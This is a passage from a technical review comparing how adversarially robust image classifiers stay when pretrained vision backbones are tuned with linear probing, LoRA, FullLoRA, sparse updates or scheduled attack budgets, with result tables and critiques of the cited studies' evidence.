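| Linear probing | 19.87 | 21.91 | 32.72 | 47.10 |

On Caltech-256, linear probing kept at least 23 points more robust accuracy than any other method, though its clean accuracy was about four points below the best. On CIFAR-10, however, LoRA was slightly more robust than linear probing on the ViT, and linear probing's clean accuracy was more than eight points below the best on both models. Hua and colleagues suggest that features learned from ImageNet photographs suit Caltech-256 but need more adaptation for CIFAR-10's tiny images.

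Freezing most of the weights helps somewhat. LoRA and prompts kept more robustness than full fine-tuning in all four tests. But on Caltech-256 LoRA's advantage was only 0.1 points on one model and 1.3 on the other, and BitFit did worse than full fine-tuning on the ViT. Small changes inside the network are evidently enough to undo robust pretraining. Removing the LoRA matrices restores the robust backbone, but that doesn't protect the tuned model in use.

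Linear probing passes on a backbone's weaknesses too, including any backdoor an attacker has planted in it. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) compared ResNets pretrained with and without labels and found that the models most vulnerable on ImageNet were generally also the most vulnerable after linear probing on other datasets. For MoCoV3, one of the more robust models, attacks computed for each image reduced accuracy by 54% on ImageNet and 56% after linear probing. Attacking the backbone before linear probing can therefore help a developer estimate how vulnerable the resulting model will be.

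### Robust training before the task is known

If linear probing preserves robustness, the developer of a backbone could do adversarial training once, and those who later adapt it wouldn't have to repeat it. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves that this can work in a simplified setting. A transformer with linear attention adapts to each new task using labelled examples in its input, without changing any weights. Each task is to separate classes drawn from normal distributions. After adversarial pretraining, a deep enough model approaches the lowest error that any classifier could achieve under attack, even when the task is absent from pretraining and the labelled examples are all unaltered. A model pretrained without adversarial training can't reach this optimum, however many tasks and examples it gets.

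The proof uses a much simpler model and data than any of the experiments, so we can't use it to predict how much robustness a real backbone will pass on. But it shows that adapting a model on unaltered examples doesn't necessarily destroy its robustness.

Speech systems often give the new classifier a combination of outputs from several layers of a frozen backbone, so protecting only the last layer leaves the earlier ones vulnerable. *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Speech Foundation Models via Hierarchical Stabilization* (2026) therefore trains the backbone to keep its features stable under attack at every hidden layer. Developers can then train a classifier on top without using adversarial examples.

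*How to Enhance Downstream Adversarial Robustness* (2025) leaves even the pretraining unchanged. It places a separately trained auto-encoder, a network that reconstructs its input, in front of the foundation model to clean up attacked images. This suits a developer who can't change the model's weights. A convincing test would need an adaptive attack on both networks together.

### Adding adversarial training

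Hua and colleagues then repeated the tuning with adversarial training at 8/255. They started from ordinary ImageNet backbones, from CLIP's image encoder and from the robust backbones. Robust accuracy on Caltech-256 was:

| Method | Ordinary ViT (%) | CLIP ViT (%) | Robust ViT (%) | Ordinary Swin (%) | Robust Swin (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 25.91 | 5.29 | 36.68 | 34.77 | 49.13 |
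| Adapters | 10.94 | 6.60 | 46.51 | 10.27 | 52.73 |
| LoRA | 1.07 | 4.86 | 45.16 | 0.28 | 50.25 |
| BitFit | 16.07 | 4.95 | 47.19 | 1.44 | 52.43 |
| Deep visual prompts | 9.89 | 4.86 | 46.79 | 18.36 | 53.07 |
| Linear probing | 0.50 | 0.54 | 48.22 | 0.60 | 54.47 |

Full fine-tuning was clearly the best method when starting from ordinary backbones, where every parameter-efficient method stayed below 20%, but it came last when starting from robust ones. CLIP's much larger pretraining dataset did not make up for the lack of robust pretraining, and full fine-tuning also failed with CLIP.

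The gaps were smaller on CIFAR-10. Starting from the ordinary ViT, LoRA reached 47.68% and full fine-tuning 50.45%, but adapters reached only 29.13%. Linear probing scored below 2% with every ordinary backbone on both datasets, as expected from the argument about collisions in a frozen encoder.

Some of the failures on Caltech-256 look like failed training runs rather than limits of tuning few parameters. LoRA on the ordinary Swin classified only 0.29% of unaltered images correctly, slightly worse than guessing among the 257 classes. With LoRA on CLIP, clean and robust accuracy were both exactly 4.86%, which suggests that the model gave nearly the same answer for every image. These models never learned the task, so their results are weak evidence of how robust LoRA could be with a better training recipe.

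Hua and colleagues divide the final robustness into an inherited part, which is the robust accuracy after ordinary tuning, and a newly trained part, which is the rest. For Swin on Caltech-256, the newly trained part makes up more than 99% of the robustness with full fine-tuning, 78% with prompts and about 13% with linear probing.

Dividing the robustness between pretraining and tuning is misleading, because ordinary tuning can destroy robustness that adversarial tuning would have kept. The clearest example is LoRA on Swin, where robust pretraining followed by ordinary tuning gave 1.49%, adversarial tuning of an ordinary backbone gave 0.28%, and the two together gave 50.25%. Almost all of the robustness depends on having both, so it can't be split into shares. Even for full fine-tuning, replacing the ordinary Swin with the robust one added 14 points, although pretraining's share calculated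 by subtraction is only 0.16 points.

A robust backbone gives LoRA and adapters a very good starting point, but they need adversarial training to benefit from it. Only linear probing keeps much robustness without adversarial training.

### Predicting when linear probing will do well

Since linear probing did well on Caltech-256 and badly on CIFAR-10, Hua and colleagues looked for a cheap way to predict the result. They define transferred accuracy as

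(clean accuracy of linear probing − clean accuracy of full fine-tuning) / clean accuracy of full fine-tuning,

with both models tuned on unaltered images. Transferred robustness is the same ratio, but with the robust accuracies of two adversarially trained models. For Swin on Caltech-256, transferred accuracy is (85.01 − 87.89)/87.89, or −3.3%, and transferred robustness is (54.47 − 49.13)/49.13, or +10.9%. On CIFAR-10 the figures are −8.4% and −36.9%.

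Over five datasets, the correlation between the two ratios was 0.896, so adversarial linear probing is likely to do well on a dataset where ordinary linear probing nearly matches ordinary full fine-tuning. This agrees with Nern and colleagues' finding that attacks move a robust backbone's features much less on some datasets than on others.

The correlation is based on less evidence than it seems. Hua and colleagues compared every full fine-tuning run with every linear-probing run on the same dataset, so 11 settings on CIFAR-10 (five for one method and six for the other) became 30 points on the graph. A poor learning rate for full fine-tuning would also lower the baseline in both ratios, raising both and creating some correlation by itself. The rule is plausible, but it is based on five datasets and is best used to decide whether linear probing is worth trying.

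### Training the head first

A new classification layer with random weights may distort a robust backbone early in training, as random heads seemed to do in small text models. Hua and colleagues therefore propose robust linear initialisation, which trains the new layer by adversarial linear probing before continuing adversarial training with full fine-tuning or a parameter-efficient method. LoRA matrices and adapters start at zero, so the second stage starts from exactly the model that linear probing produced.

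The table gives robust accuracy for Swin under ten-step PGD at 8/255. The last column leaves out Stanford Dogs.

| Method | Starting head | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Caltech-256 | CUB-200 | Stanford Dogs | Average | Average without Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | Random | 59.12 | 35.62 | 49.13 | 31.55 | 24.79 | 40.04 | 43.86 |
| Adapters | Random | 55.70 | 34.74 | 52.73 | 26.73 | 42.24 | 42.43 | 42.48 |
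| LoRA | Random | 56.88 | 34.83 | 50.25 | 29.65 | 39.24 | 42.17 | 42.90 |
| BitFit | Random | 56.94 | 36.72 | 52.43 | 29.88 | 42.75 | 43.74 | 43.99 |
| Deep visual prompts | Random | 57.38 | 35.60 | 53.07 | 26.46 | 43.10 | 43.12 | 43.13 |
| Linear probing | Random | 37.30 | 25.46 | 54.47 | 24.56 | 45.45 | 37.45 | 35.45 |
| Full fine-tuning | Robust | 60.85 | 37.38 | 55.42 | 32.03 | 45.57 | 46.25 | 46.42 |
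| Adapters | Robust | 55.69 | 34.33 | 54.32 | 25.22 | 47.12 | 43.34 | 42.39 |
| LoRA | Robust | 58.62 | 35.18 | 54.50 | 26.77 | 46.76 | 44.37 | 43.77 |
| BitFit | Robust | 58.39 | 35.17 | 54.49 | 25.70 | 47.27 | 44.20 | 43.44 |

With a random head, every parameter-efficient method except linear probing has a higher five-dataset average than full fine-tuning. But this is entirely due to Stanford Dogs. Without that dataset, full fine-tuning matches BitFit and has a higher average than the other methods.

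Stanford Dogs is an unusual test of transfer because its photographs come from ImageNet and nearly all its breeds are also ImageNet classes. The backbone had therefore already learned to recognise them under attack. Linear probing reached 91.55% accuracy on unaltered dog images, while full fine-tuning from a randomly initialised head reached only 65.85%. The last column is a better guide for developers whose task is not already part of the pretraining data.

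With a robust head, full fine-tuning has the highest average robust accuracy, with or without Stanford Dogs, and it leads on each of the other four datasets. It also has the highest average clean accuracy, at 84.01% compared with 81.39% for LoRA. The parameter-efficient methods benefit much less from the robust head. Without Stanford Dogs, adapters and BitFit do slightly worse with it than with a random head. This makes sense if the main danger is early damage to the pretrained weights, because these methods keep those weights frozen.

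On some datasets, the second stage of training barely changed accuracy. On Caltech-256, LoRA and BitFit with a robust head were within 0.03 points of plain linear probing on both clean and robust accuracy. On Stanford Dogs, full fine-tuning had the same clean accuracy as linear probing, 91.55%, and nearly the same robust accuracy. Much of what the robust head adds on these two datasets therefore comes from linear probing.

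Models with a robust head were also trained over a wider range of learning rates. On Stanford Dogs, full fine-tuning with a robust head did best at a lower rate than any tried with a random head, so the 21-point improvement may not be due to the head alone.

Hua and colleagues found that a head trained by ordinary linear probing, which takes less compute because it uses no adversarial attacks, gives part of the benefit of a robust head. Adversarial full fine-tuning reached 52.85% robust accuracy on Caltech-256 from this head, compared with 49.13% from a random head and 55.42% from a robust one. A developer with the compute for adversarial full fine-tuning therefore has little reason to start from a random head.

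Hua and colleagues also report higher robust accuracy than TWINS and AutoLoRa, which averaged 36.41% and 39.32% on the same datasets. But the TWINS and AutoLoRa results are for ResNet-50, while Hua and colleagues used Swin, so the comparison doesn't show which tuning method is better.

### AutoAttack and the size of the budget

The AutoAttack results support the main finding. With a robust head, full fine-tuning averaged 57.0%, compared with 53.7% for LoRA, 53.5% for BitFit and 52.4% for adapters. With a random head, BitFit had the highest average at 52.5%, compared with 48.3% for full fine-tuning. Without Stanford Dogs, however, full fine-tuning led by about a point. The AutoAttack averages are higher than the PGD averages because they combine a budget of 8/255 for the two CIFAR datasets with 4/255 for the others.

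AutoAttack is less kind to linear probing. For Stanford Dogs, Hua and colleagues report results at both budgets. These are for models with a random head:

| Method | PGD, 8/255 (%) | AutoAttack, 8/255 (%) | AutoAttack, 4/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 24.79 | 20.1 | 42.5 |
| Adapters | 42.24 | 36.3 | 68.5 |
| LoRA | 39.24 | 32.4 | 63.3 |
| BitFit | 42.75 | 35.9 | 67.3 |
| Deep visual prompts | 43.10 | 34.4 | 67.3 |
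| Linear probing | 45.45 | 30.9 | 73.5 |

Linear probing is five points ahead of the next method at a perturbation budget of 4/255, but fifth of six at 8/255. Hua and colleagues point out that the backbone's robust pretraining used a budget of 4/255, and that linear probing can't change the features to resist anything stronger. The other methods can, because they alter the features during adversarial training at 8/255. This explanation fits the numbers well, though they come from one dataset.

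The ranking also depends on the attack. At the same budget of 8/255, linear probing ranks first under PGD and fifth under AutoAttack. It drops nearly 15 points from PGD to AutoAttack, while no other method drops more than nine. It also drops the most on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, so ten-step PGD seems to overestimate the robustness of linear probing in particular. On Caltech-256, linear probing leads under PGD but falls behind adapters under AutoAttack, 65.7% to 66.7%, even though AutoAttack used the smaller budget, which should favour linear probing.

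The 47.10% robust accuracy that linear probing inherited on Caltech-256 without adversarial training is probably too high, because it was measured only with PGD. Its lead of more than 35 points over the next method is much too large to come entirely from this overestimate.

### Ordinary backbones with a gradually stronger attack

Most public backbones were not pretrained for robustness, so it matters whether the failures seen with these backbones are inevitable. In *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models*, Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues (2025) argue that many of these failures come from training on attacks that are too strong too early in fine-tuning. They fully fine-tuned six such backbones on five datasets: Caltech-256, CUB-200, Stanford Dogs, Stanford Cars (196 car models) and FGVC-Aircraft (100 aircraft variants).

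With a fixed budget of 4/255, the models took a long time to start learning. Over 50 epochs of training, Swin's accuracy on unaltered validation images first exceeded 5% around epoch 10 for Caltech-256, around epoch 25 for cars and after epoch 30 for aircraft. Without attacks, accuracy rose from the first epoch. Longer delays went with lower final accuracy.

Their remedy, Epsilon-Scheduling, trains without attacks for 12 epochs, raises the budget steadily until epoch 37 and then holds it at the target. If the target is 8/255, the budget at epoch 20 is

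8/255 × (20 − 12)/(37 − 12) ≈ 2.6/255.

The table gives a selection of results at a target of 8/255, under a ten-step version of PGD that adjusts its own step size.

| Backbone and dataset | Fixed budget, clean (%) | Fixed budget, robust (%) | Scheduled, clean (%) | Scheduled, robust (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin, Caltech-256 | 68.87 | 38.10 | 80.27 | 38.67 |
| Swin, aircraft | 4.20 | 2.70 | 69.20 | 22.40 |
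| Swin, Stanford Dogs | 46.05 | 11.08 | 60.49 | 8.73 |
| CLIP ViT, Caltech-256 | 23.02 | 7.29 | 70.68 | 33.70 |
| CLIP ConvNeXt, cars | 1.30 | 1.10 | 90.00 | 55.20 |

Gradually strengthening the attack during training raised clean accuracy in all 30 combinations of backbone and dataset, and robust accuracy in all but three. Testing with AutoAttack lowered the scheduled Swin models' robust accuracy on cars and aircraft by less than a point, so a weak attack doesn't explain the gains. The increase has to be gradual. When Ngnawé and colleagues switched Swin from no attack to the full 4/255 at epoch 12, clean accuracy on cars ended at 1.9%, compared with 84.7% under the schedule.

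Ngnawé and colleagues fully fine-tuned CLIP on Caltech-256 with a fixed budget and got 7.29% robust accuracy, close to the 5.29% that Hua and colleagues had found. The schedule raised it to 33.70%. The earlier failure was therefore largely due to the training recipe, and CLIP's encoder was a much better starting point than the first experiment suggested.

Robust pretraining still helps in most cases. At 4/255, a robust Swin tuned with a fixed budget reached 56.5% robust accuracy on aircraft and 60.1% on cars, compared with 32.0% and 43.2% for an ordinary Swin tuned with the schedule. On cars, however, a CLIP ConvNeXt (a modern convolutional network) tuned with the schedule reached 74.1%, compared with 68.4% for a robust ConvNeXt. The claim in *TWINS* that robust pretraining is "indispensable" is therefore too strong, at least for full fine-tuning.

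*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) also reports mixed results. In its overall ranking after five epochs of full fine-tuning, robustly pretrained models ranked first to third. An ordinary ViT and a CLIP ConvNeXt came sixth and seventh, just ahead of a robustly pretrained ConvNeXt of the same base size.

The schedule is less useful when the backbone is already robust. On aircraft at 4/255, it raised the robust Swin's clean accuracy from 74.0% to 77.2% but reduced robust accuracy from 56.5% to 49.9%. The initial epochs without attacks presumably erase some of the robustness from pretraining, as ordinary full fine-tuning did in Hua and colleagues' experiments.

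Ngnawé and colleagues didn't try the schedule with LoRA or any other parameter-efficient method. It might help in some of the runs where LoRA failed to learn Caltech-256 at all. Placing LoRA in more layers has also given better results with ordinary backbones. The schedule can't help linear probing, which leaves the encoder's features unchanged whatever the attack schedule.

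## Adversarial training of image classifiers with few trainable parameters

Most public image models are not robust to attacks, so a developer who wants a robust classifier usually has to train it against them. Hua and colleagues found that adversarial training with LoRA worked on CIFAR-10 from a backbone that was not already robust, but failed completely on Caltech-256. Later work has tried two main remedies, which are adding a modified form of LoRA to more of the network and training a small selection of the model's own weights. Both come close to full fine-tuning, but the training recipe seems to matter at least as much as the kind of update.

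The experiments below use a base-size vision transformer (ViT-B) with ordinary pretraining and a budget of 8/255, unless the text says otherwise.

### FullLoRA

In *FullLoRA*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compared a ViT-B trained normally on CIFAR-10 with one trained adversarially. They averaged the absolute values of each type of parameter in each block. The parameters of the layer normalisations, which come just before the attention and feed-forward layers, differed most between the two models. A layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a token's vector, divides by its standard deviation, then multiplies each of the 768 features by a learned scale and adds a learned bias. Adversarial training changed these scales and biases considerably, but ordinary LoRA leaves them frozen.

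LoRA can't easily make up for this elsewhere. Suppose adversarial training would multiply the scale of feature i by a factor cᵢ. If the scales are frozen, the next weight matrix W has to change by

W(C − I)

to have the same effect, where C is the diagonal matrix of the factors cᵢ and I is the identity matrix. If every factor differs from 1, this change generally has rank 768, and a rank-32 LoRA can only approximate it.

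Yuan and colleagues' remedy is a module called LNLoRA, which puts a new, trainable layer normalisation in front of each LoRA update. The layer then computes

h = Wx + BA(α ⊙ (x − μ)/σ + β),

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of x, α and β are the new scale and bias, and ⊙ multiplies feature by feature. The full method, FullLoRA, adds these modules to the attention and feed-forward layers, as usual, and also to the classification head and the layer that turns image patches into vectors.

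LNLoRA's update still has rank 32 at most, the same limit that motivated the method, because multiplying the features by α before applying A is equivalent to rescaling the columns of A, which LoRA could already learn to do. The module adds a trainable constant, BAβ, and puts every token on a common scale before the update, which may make training easier. However, developers can't merge the module into W after training, because μ and σ depend on the input.

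Yuan and colleagues trained for 40 epochs at rank 32 and tested with AutoAttack:

| Dataset | Full fine-tuning (%) | LoRA (%) | FullLoRA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 48.26 | 45.13 | 46.97 |
| CIFAR-100 | 27.49 | 22.53 | 25.80 |
| Imagenette (ten easy ImageNet classes) | 67.60 | 60.00 | 64.02 |
| TinyImageNet (200 classes) | 22.07 | 18.42 | 20.80 |
| ImageNet | 47.39 | 42.32 | 45.17 |

FullLoRA trained 4.85 million parameters on CIFAR-10, compared with 85.15 million for full fine-tuning. On every dataset, it closes between half and two thirds of the robustness gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning, but remains 1.3 to 3.6 points behind full fine-tuning. Yuan and colleagues describe the two methods' robustness as comparable, though "close" would be more accurate. Random variation is unlikely to explain the remaining gap, since FullLoRA's results over five runs had a standard deviation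 of only about 0.1 points. Some developers might still prefer FullLoRA for its higher clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, which is 87.16% compared with 82.83% for full fine-tuning.

Most of the improvement over LoRA comes from adapting more layers. On CIFAR-10, extending ordinary LoRA to the patch layer and the head raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 45.13% to 46.26%, while adding only about 50,000 parameters. The new normalisation raised it further to 46.94%. No experiment combined ordinary LoRA with unfrozen layer normalisations, which would have tested the original diagnosis more directly. Training only the normalisations isn't sufficient, as it gave 20.97%.

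Two other groups found smaller benefits when they ran FullLoRA themselves. In *Hyper Adversarial Tuning for Boosting Adversarial Robustness of Pretrained Large Vision Models*, Lv, Cao and colleagues (2024) found that FullLoRA beat LoRA by 2.3 points under PGD-20 on CIFAR-10 but trailed it by 0.1 points under AutoAttack. The other comparison comes from the work on sparse updates.

### Training a selected few weights

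In *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, Wang, Ding and Wang add no new modules. They choose a small share of the existing weights and train only those. To choose them, they run one epoch of adversarial training and give each weight θᵢ the score

sᵢ = E |∂L(x + δ, y; θ)/∂θᵢ|,

which is the average size of the loss gradient for that weight on attacked images. They consider only the weight matrices in the attention and feed-forward layers. A mask m then has the value 1 for weights with scores in the top 5% and 0 for all others, and each training step is

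θ ← θ − η (m ⊙ ∇L),

where η is the learning rate. The mask stays fixed throughout training. The finished model has the same shape as the original, like a model with LoRA merged into it.

On CIFAR-10, the top 5% of weights accounted for 67.7% of the total gradient size over adversarial training in ViT-B and 43.2% in a ResNet-50. Wang, Ding and Wang interpret this concentration as a sign that robustness depends on a small set of weights, which they call robustness-critical parameters. They don't report how concentrated the gradients are in ordinary training, so the pattern may not be specific to robustness.

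To test whether these weights matter, they took a model that had undergone adversarial full fine-tuning and set some of its weights to zero:

| Weights set to zero | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under PGD-20 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.04 | 43.60 |
| Random 5% | 81.83 | 39.48 |
| Top 5% by score | 29.82 | 3.70 |

The selected weights are clearly important, but the test doesn't show that they are important for robustness in particular. Clean accuracy also collapsed, and a network this badly damaged would probably do poorly under attack. Robust accuracy fell proportionally more than clean accuracy, but this also happened when Wang, Ding and Wang removed random weights, or the largest weights from a sparsely tuned model. Setting weights to zero is also the wrong comparison for a tuning method, because a frozen weight keeps its pretrained value. Resetting the selected weights to their pretrained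 values would have better tested whether they needed to change.

The training results are more persuasive. On CIFAR-10 they were:

| Method | Parameters trained (millions) | Clean accuracy (%) | PGD-20 (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.2 | 85.04 | 43.60 | 41.16 |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 4.7 | 79.51 | 41.58 | 38.63 |
| LNLoRA | 4.8 | 79.59 | 41.79 | 39.07 |
| DoRA | 4.8 | 80.16 | 43.18 | 40.29 |
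| Sparse | 3.1 | 82.55 | 44.41 | 41.61 |

DoRA is a variant of LoRA that separates a weight matrix into magnitudes and directions. It trains the magnitudes directly and applies the low-rank update to the directions.

Sparse training beats all three versions of LoRA on both clean and robust accuracy. Under AutoAttack, it leads full fine-tuning by only 0.45 points, or 45 of the 10,000 test images. Wang, Ding and Wang report no repeated runs, so the two are best treated as equal here. Sparse training also worked with very few trainable weights, reaching 40.82% with 1% of the weights and 41.68% with 7%.

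Sparse training fell further behind full fine-tuning in other settings. Under AutoAttack, it was 2.1 points behind on the smaller ViT-S and 2.7 points behind on Swin-B, although it beat LoRA by more than three points on both. The gap was even larger with MART, a form of adversarial training that gives more weight to examples the model gets wrong. MART raised full fine-tuning on ViT-B to 44.73%, which made it the most robust model in these experiments, while sparse training reached 40.50% and LoRA 38.00%.

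All of these scores are low compared with other work. A fully fine-tuned ViT-B scored 48.26% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack in Yuan and colleagues' experiments and 48.55% in Lv and colleagues'. LoRA scored 45.13% and 47.25% in the same experiments, also well above the 41.61% for sparse training. Sparse training has therefore only matched a rather weak version of full fine-tuning. The pretrained checkpoints and training recipes may differ, so these results don't show that LoRA is the better method.

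The ranking changed on new test images. On CIFAR-10.1, a collection of about 2,000 new photographs in the same ten classes, accuracy under PGD-20 was 25.05% for full fine-tuning, 27.10% for LoRA and 28.20% for sparse training. The order was the same on 10,000 images from another dataset, CINIC-10. These results give some support to Wang, Ding and Wang's view that sparse training reduces overfitting to attacked training images. They also suggest that LoRA's usual deficit of two or three points may not carry over to images from a different source.

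### Low-rank and sparse updates

Wang, Ding and Wang conclude that robustness requires sparse updates rather than low-rank ones. This claim is stronger than their evidence supports, because the comparison changes more than the form of the update.

Sparse updates don't work well merely because they are sparse. When Wang, Ding and Wang trained equally large sets of weights chosen in other ways, the results were much worse than LoRA's:

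| How the weights were chosen | Clean accuracy (%) | PGD-20 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 52.32 | 11.92 |
| Largest pretrained weights | 38.32 | 22.18 |
| Largest gradients on unaltered images | 54.33 | 25.36 |
| Largest gradients on attacked images | 82.55 | 44.41 |

The choice of weights evidently matters a lot, but the learning rate may exaggerate the difference. The runs used stochastic gradient descent, which moves each weight in proportion to its gradient. If the selected 5% of weights account for 67.7% of the total gradient and a random 5% account for about 5%, the selected weights initially move about 13 times as far in total at the same learning rate. All the runs used the same schedule, so the other sets of weights may have been undertrained. Clean accuracy of around 50% on CIFAR-10 is very low for a pretrained ViT-B, which fits this explanation. Tuning the learning rate separately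 for each set of weights would show how much of the advantage comes from the choice of weights.

The same problem could affect LoRA. B usually starts at zero and A with small random values, so at the first step A's gradient is zero and B's gradient is scaled by A's small values. The first updates to BA can therefore be much smaller than full fine-tuning's updates to W at the same learning rate. Yuan and colleagues used a learning rate of 5 for LoRA and 0.1 for full fine-tuning. Wang, Ding and Wang give only one learning rate, 0.04.

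This might explain their most striking result, on TinyImageNet, where full fine-tuning scored 18.64% under PGD-20, sparse training 18.01% and LoRA only 6.71%. They attribute LoRA's failure to its low rank. But Yuan and colleagues also trained a rank-32 LoRA with 4.7 million parameters on TinyImageNet for 40 epochs, and it scored 19.79%, compared with 23.46% for full fine-tuning, so a low rank doesn't make failure inevitable. The LoRA model that failed still had 55.53% clean accuracy, slightly more than the sparse model, as one would expect if it had learned the classes but stayed too close to its ordinary pretrained weights to become robust.

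The learning rate is probably not the whole explanation. Lv and colleagues give a rate of 0.1 for their experiments, and LoRA came within 1.3 points of full fine-tuning on CIFAR-10. Rates are also hard to compare across implementations because many multiply BA by a constant. The two TinyImageNet experiments may also have used different image sizes.

Yuan and colleagues found that raising FullLoRA's rank on CIFAR-10 only partly closed the gap with full fine-tuning. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 45.10% at rank 8, 45.82% at rank 16, 46.94% at rank 32 and 47.12% at rank 64. The last doubling added only 0.18 points, which left FullLoRA more than a point behind full fine-tuning. Rank matters somewhat at the low end, but something else seems to be responsible for much of the remaining difference.

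DoRA's results may indicate what that is. Wang, Ding and Wang argue that DoRA still trails sparse training because its directional update has a low rank. But DoRA's total change to a weight matrix usually doesn't have a low rank. If D is a diagonal matrix that rescales the columns, the new matrix is (W + BA)D, and the change is

W(D − I) + BAD.

The first term can have full rank, even if DoRA rescales rows instead, and has the same form as the change that would compensate for frozen normalisation scales. DoRA closes 56% of the gap between LoRA and sparse training while adding only about 0.1 million parameters, so LoRA's main weakness in adversarial training could be that it can't rescale features individually.

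A sparse update can do this at least partly, since a few per cent of the entries in a 768 by 768 matrix can form a full-rank change. So the results are compatible with robustness needing a high-rank change, a well-chosen set of weights, or just larger steps. But they show that a developer can get most of the available robustness on CIFAR-10 without training all the weights.

The set of selected weights also seems to change during training. When Wang, Ding and Wang recalculated the scores as training went on, the overlap with the original set fell to about 56% by epoch 10. Sparse training works even though over 40% of the weights it trains would no longer be selected by then. The choice of attack matters little, since sets chosen with different attacks overlapped by 83% to 92%.

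### Why LoRA failed on Caltech-256

On CIFAR-10, these successes do not conflict with Hua and colleagues' finding that LoRA fails without robust pretraining. The table compares the experiments, with robust accuracy measured under PGD-10 for Hua and colleagues and PGD-20 for the other experiments.

| Experiment | Training images per class | LoRA rank | Full fine-tuning (%) | LoRA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
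| Hua and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | 16 | 50.45 | 47.68 |
| Yuan and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | 32 | 52.85 | 49.96 |
| Wang, Ding and Wang, CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | 32 | 43.60 | 41.58 |
| Yuan and colleagues, TinyImageNet | 500 | 32 | 23.46 | 19.79 |
| Wang, Ding and Wang, TinyImageNet | 500 | 32 | 18.64 | 6.71 |
| Hua and colleagues, Caltech-256 | 57 | 16 | 25.91 | 1.07 |

LoRA is two to three points behind full fine-tuning in all three CIFAR-10 experiments. The complete failure occurs only on Caltech-256.

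Hua and colleagues adapted only the query and value matrices at rank 16, which gave about 590,000 LoRA parameters. Yuan and colleagues used eight times as many by adapting the query, key and value matrices and both feed-forward matrices at rank 32. The smaller LoRA probably made the task harder, but it can't be the whole reason for the failure, because the same configuration worked on CIFAR-10 and, starting from a robust backbone, on Caltech-256. BitFit also trains far fewer parameters than this LoRA, yet it did much better on Caltech-256 when both started from an ordinary ViT, where LoRA failed.

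A small training set doesn't fully explain the result either. Hua and colleagues had 14,649 training images for Caltech-256, and Yuan and colleagues had about 13,000 for Imagenette, on which LoRA reached 60.00% accuracy under AutoAttack. But Imagenette has only ten classes, all of them in the backbone's pretraining data, while Caltech-256 has 257 classes and so very few images of each. A model trained on Caltech-256 therefore has much less to learn from while the attack disrupts its features.

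The optimiser settings are another likely cause. Hua and colleagues searched learning rates for LoRA between 0.001 and 0.05. For the robust Swin with a random head, the lowest rate, 0.001, worked best on Caltech-256. When they tried lower rates with a robust head, the best was 0.0001. They used AdamW, which adjusts the step size for each parameter and usually needs much lower rates than stochastic gradient descent. The lowest rate in the original search may therefore have been too high for an ordinary backbone, though they don't report testing this.

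Raising the attack budget gradually, as Ngnawé and colleagues did for full fine-tuning, might also help. One version of their schedule should be easy to try with LoRA. This version trains without attacks until validation accuracy stops improving, then raises the budget steadily until the end of training. For a fully fine-tuned Swin on aircraft at 8/255, it gave 18.6% robust accuracy, about four points less than the schedule with preset epochs.

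The Caltech-256 result therefore most plausibly comes from a combination of a small LoRA, few images per class and a poor training recipe. Varying these separately could settle the question, but no one seems to have done so. Until then, a developer with an ordinary backbone and little data has good reason to compare LoRA with full fine-tuning before relying on LoRA. If LoRA's clean accuracy is close to chance, the first things to change are the learning rate and the attack schedule.

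### Training cost

Parameter-efficient adversarial training may not save any time at all. Wang, Ding and Wang measured the cost on CIFAR-10 with a single RTX 4090 graphics card:

| Method | Peak memory (GiB) | Time per step (seconds) | Time for 40 epochs (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 6.55 | 1.12 | 4.86 |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 6.13 | 1.63 | 7.08 |
| Sparse | 5.58 | 1.11 | 4.84 |

LoRA reduced memory by only 6% and took 46% longer per step. Most of the memory was used for activations, the intermediate results stored to compute gradients, and freezing weights does little to reduce these. The savings would be greater for larger models. Wang, Ding and Wang estimate that sparse training with the Adam optimiser would save 4.5 GiB on a model with 632 million weights and 42 GiB on one with 5.9 billion.

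Yuan and colleagues, by contrast, found that LoRA and FullLoRA were faster than full fine-tuning. On an RTX 3090, LoRA took 8.10 hours, FullLoRA 8.39 and full fine-tuning 11.17. On ImageNet, FullLoRA took 153 hours and full fine-tuning 207.

One reason for the disagreement may be that some implementations compute weight gradients during the attack and then discard them. The effect can be estimated roughly. Suppose that the forward pass, the gradients for layer inputs and the gradients for weights each take one unit of time to compute. An attack needs only the first two. With ten attack steps followed by one training step, full fine-tuning takes 10 × 2 + 3 = 23 units and LoRA takes about 10 × 2 + 2 = 22, a saving of 4%. If the attack also computes the weight gradients, full fine-tuning takes 11 × 3 = 33 units, and LoRA appears to save a third. Yuan and colleagues' saving of 27% is close to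 this, but they don't describe their implementation in enough detail to confirm that it computes the unneeded gradients.

LoRA's extra matrix multiplications also take time at every attack step. The weights don't change during an attack, so a developer could avoid most of this extra time by temporarily adding BA to W before each attack, though this wouldn't work with LNLoRA.

Speeding up the attack can save more time than training fewer parameters. Yuan and colleagues tested AGAT, a method that speeds up adversarial training by discarding image patches that receive little attention. Full fine-tuning with AGAT took 5.76 hours on CIFAR-10, about half the usual time, but accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 48.26% to 42.86%. Adding FullLoRA reduced the time to 3.93 hours and the accuracy to 41.03%.

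### Other recent methods

Lv and colleagues combine four adversarial training methods in one set of LoRA updates. Their approach, HyperAT, trains a small additional network to generate the LoRA matrices. For each batch of images, HyperAT picks one of the four methods at random, and the network generates the matrices for that method. After training, HyperAT averages the four sets of matrices.

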